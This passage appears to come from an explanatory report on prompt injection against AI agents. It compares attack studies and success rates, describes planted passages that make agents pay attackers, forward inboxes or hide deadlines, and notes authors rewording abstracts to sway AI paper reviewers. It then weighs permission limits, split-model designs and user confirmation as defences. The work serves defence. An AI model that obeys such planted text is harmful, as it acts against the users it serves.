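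| Khodayari and colleagues | Text on his own or another site | Neither the model nor the request | No | 1.6% of runs |
| Li and colleagues | The wording of an abstract | Not the model | No instruction to conceal | Over 50% when the first AI review said "reject" |

These results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the attackers had different goals. Li and colleagues only had to shift an opinion the model was already going to give, whereas the competition's participants had to make an agent do something its user hadn't asked for. Khodayari and colleagues' test is the closest to what a model encounters on the web today, but it covered only summaries, and its models had no tools to misuse. The rates also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% of the competition's successful attacks, while the later Gemini 3 Pro followed 16%.

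### Limits on what a planted passage can do

A filter has to decide whether a passage is malicious, and a clever attacker can mislead it. A developer can also limit what the model is able to do once it has read the passage. Let p be the chance that a passage takes control of the agent, and T the set of actions the agent can then take. The expected harm is at most

p × (the harm of the worst action in T).

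Suppose an agent can pay bills of up to £10,000, and each planted passage has a 0.5% chance of making it pay the attacker. The expected loss is up to £50 per passage. A filter that cuts the chance to 0.05% reduces this to £5, but an attacker who gets past it can still take £10,000. If the agent can spend only £20 a day without its user's approval, it can lose at most £20 a day, even if every passage succeeds. This limit holds whatever the passage says, so nobody has to classify the text.

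Separating instructions from data applies the same idea inside the system. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, or letting a model deal with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. Suppose a user wants the total of this month's invoices. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan, which is to find the invoices, read the amount on each and add them up. A second model, which has no tools and can return only a number, reads the e-mails. If an e-mail contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, the second model can't follow it, and the number it returns can't change the plan. The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong number.

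By contrast, training a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, lowers p, sometimes a lot, but the model still makes the decision. Vassilev and colleagues say that no current measure gives full protection, and that designers may have to assume that injections will succeed. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for systems that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering their actions.

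These restrictions make the agent less useful. In the competition, the harmful actions were close to the agent's job. A mail assistant that can't mark messages as read can't hide a deadline from the user, but it can't tidy the inbox either. The plan in the invoice example works because the user knew in advance what the agent had to do. If the request is "deal with whatever these e-mails ask for", the plan has to depend on the e-mails.

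The agent can ask the user to confirm actions that are risky but necessary, as a voice assistant can, so the attacker needs a request that looks ordinary. The system should show the actual recipient and amount, taken from the action itself, because a planted passage may be able to control a description written by the model. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests.

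Restricting permissions does little to protect an AI reviewer of scientific papers. Even if the reviewer has no tools and returns only a score from 1 to 10, an author who manipulates it into giving a 10 has succeeded. Removing hidden text would stop hidden instructions, but it would not stop an author from rewording the abstract to raise the score, because the abstract contains no instruction to remove and the reviewer has to read it.
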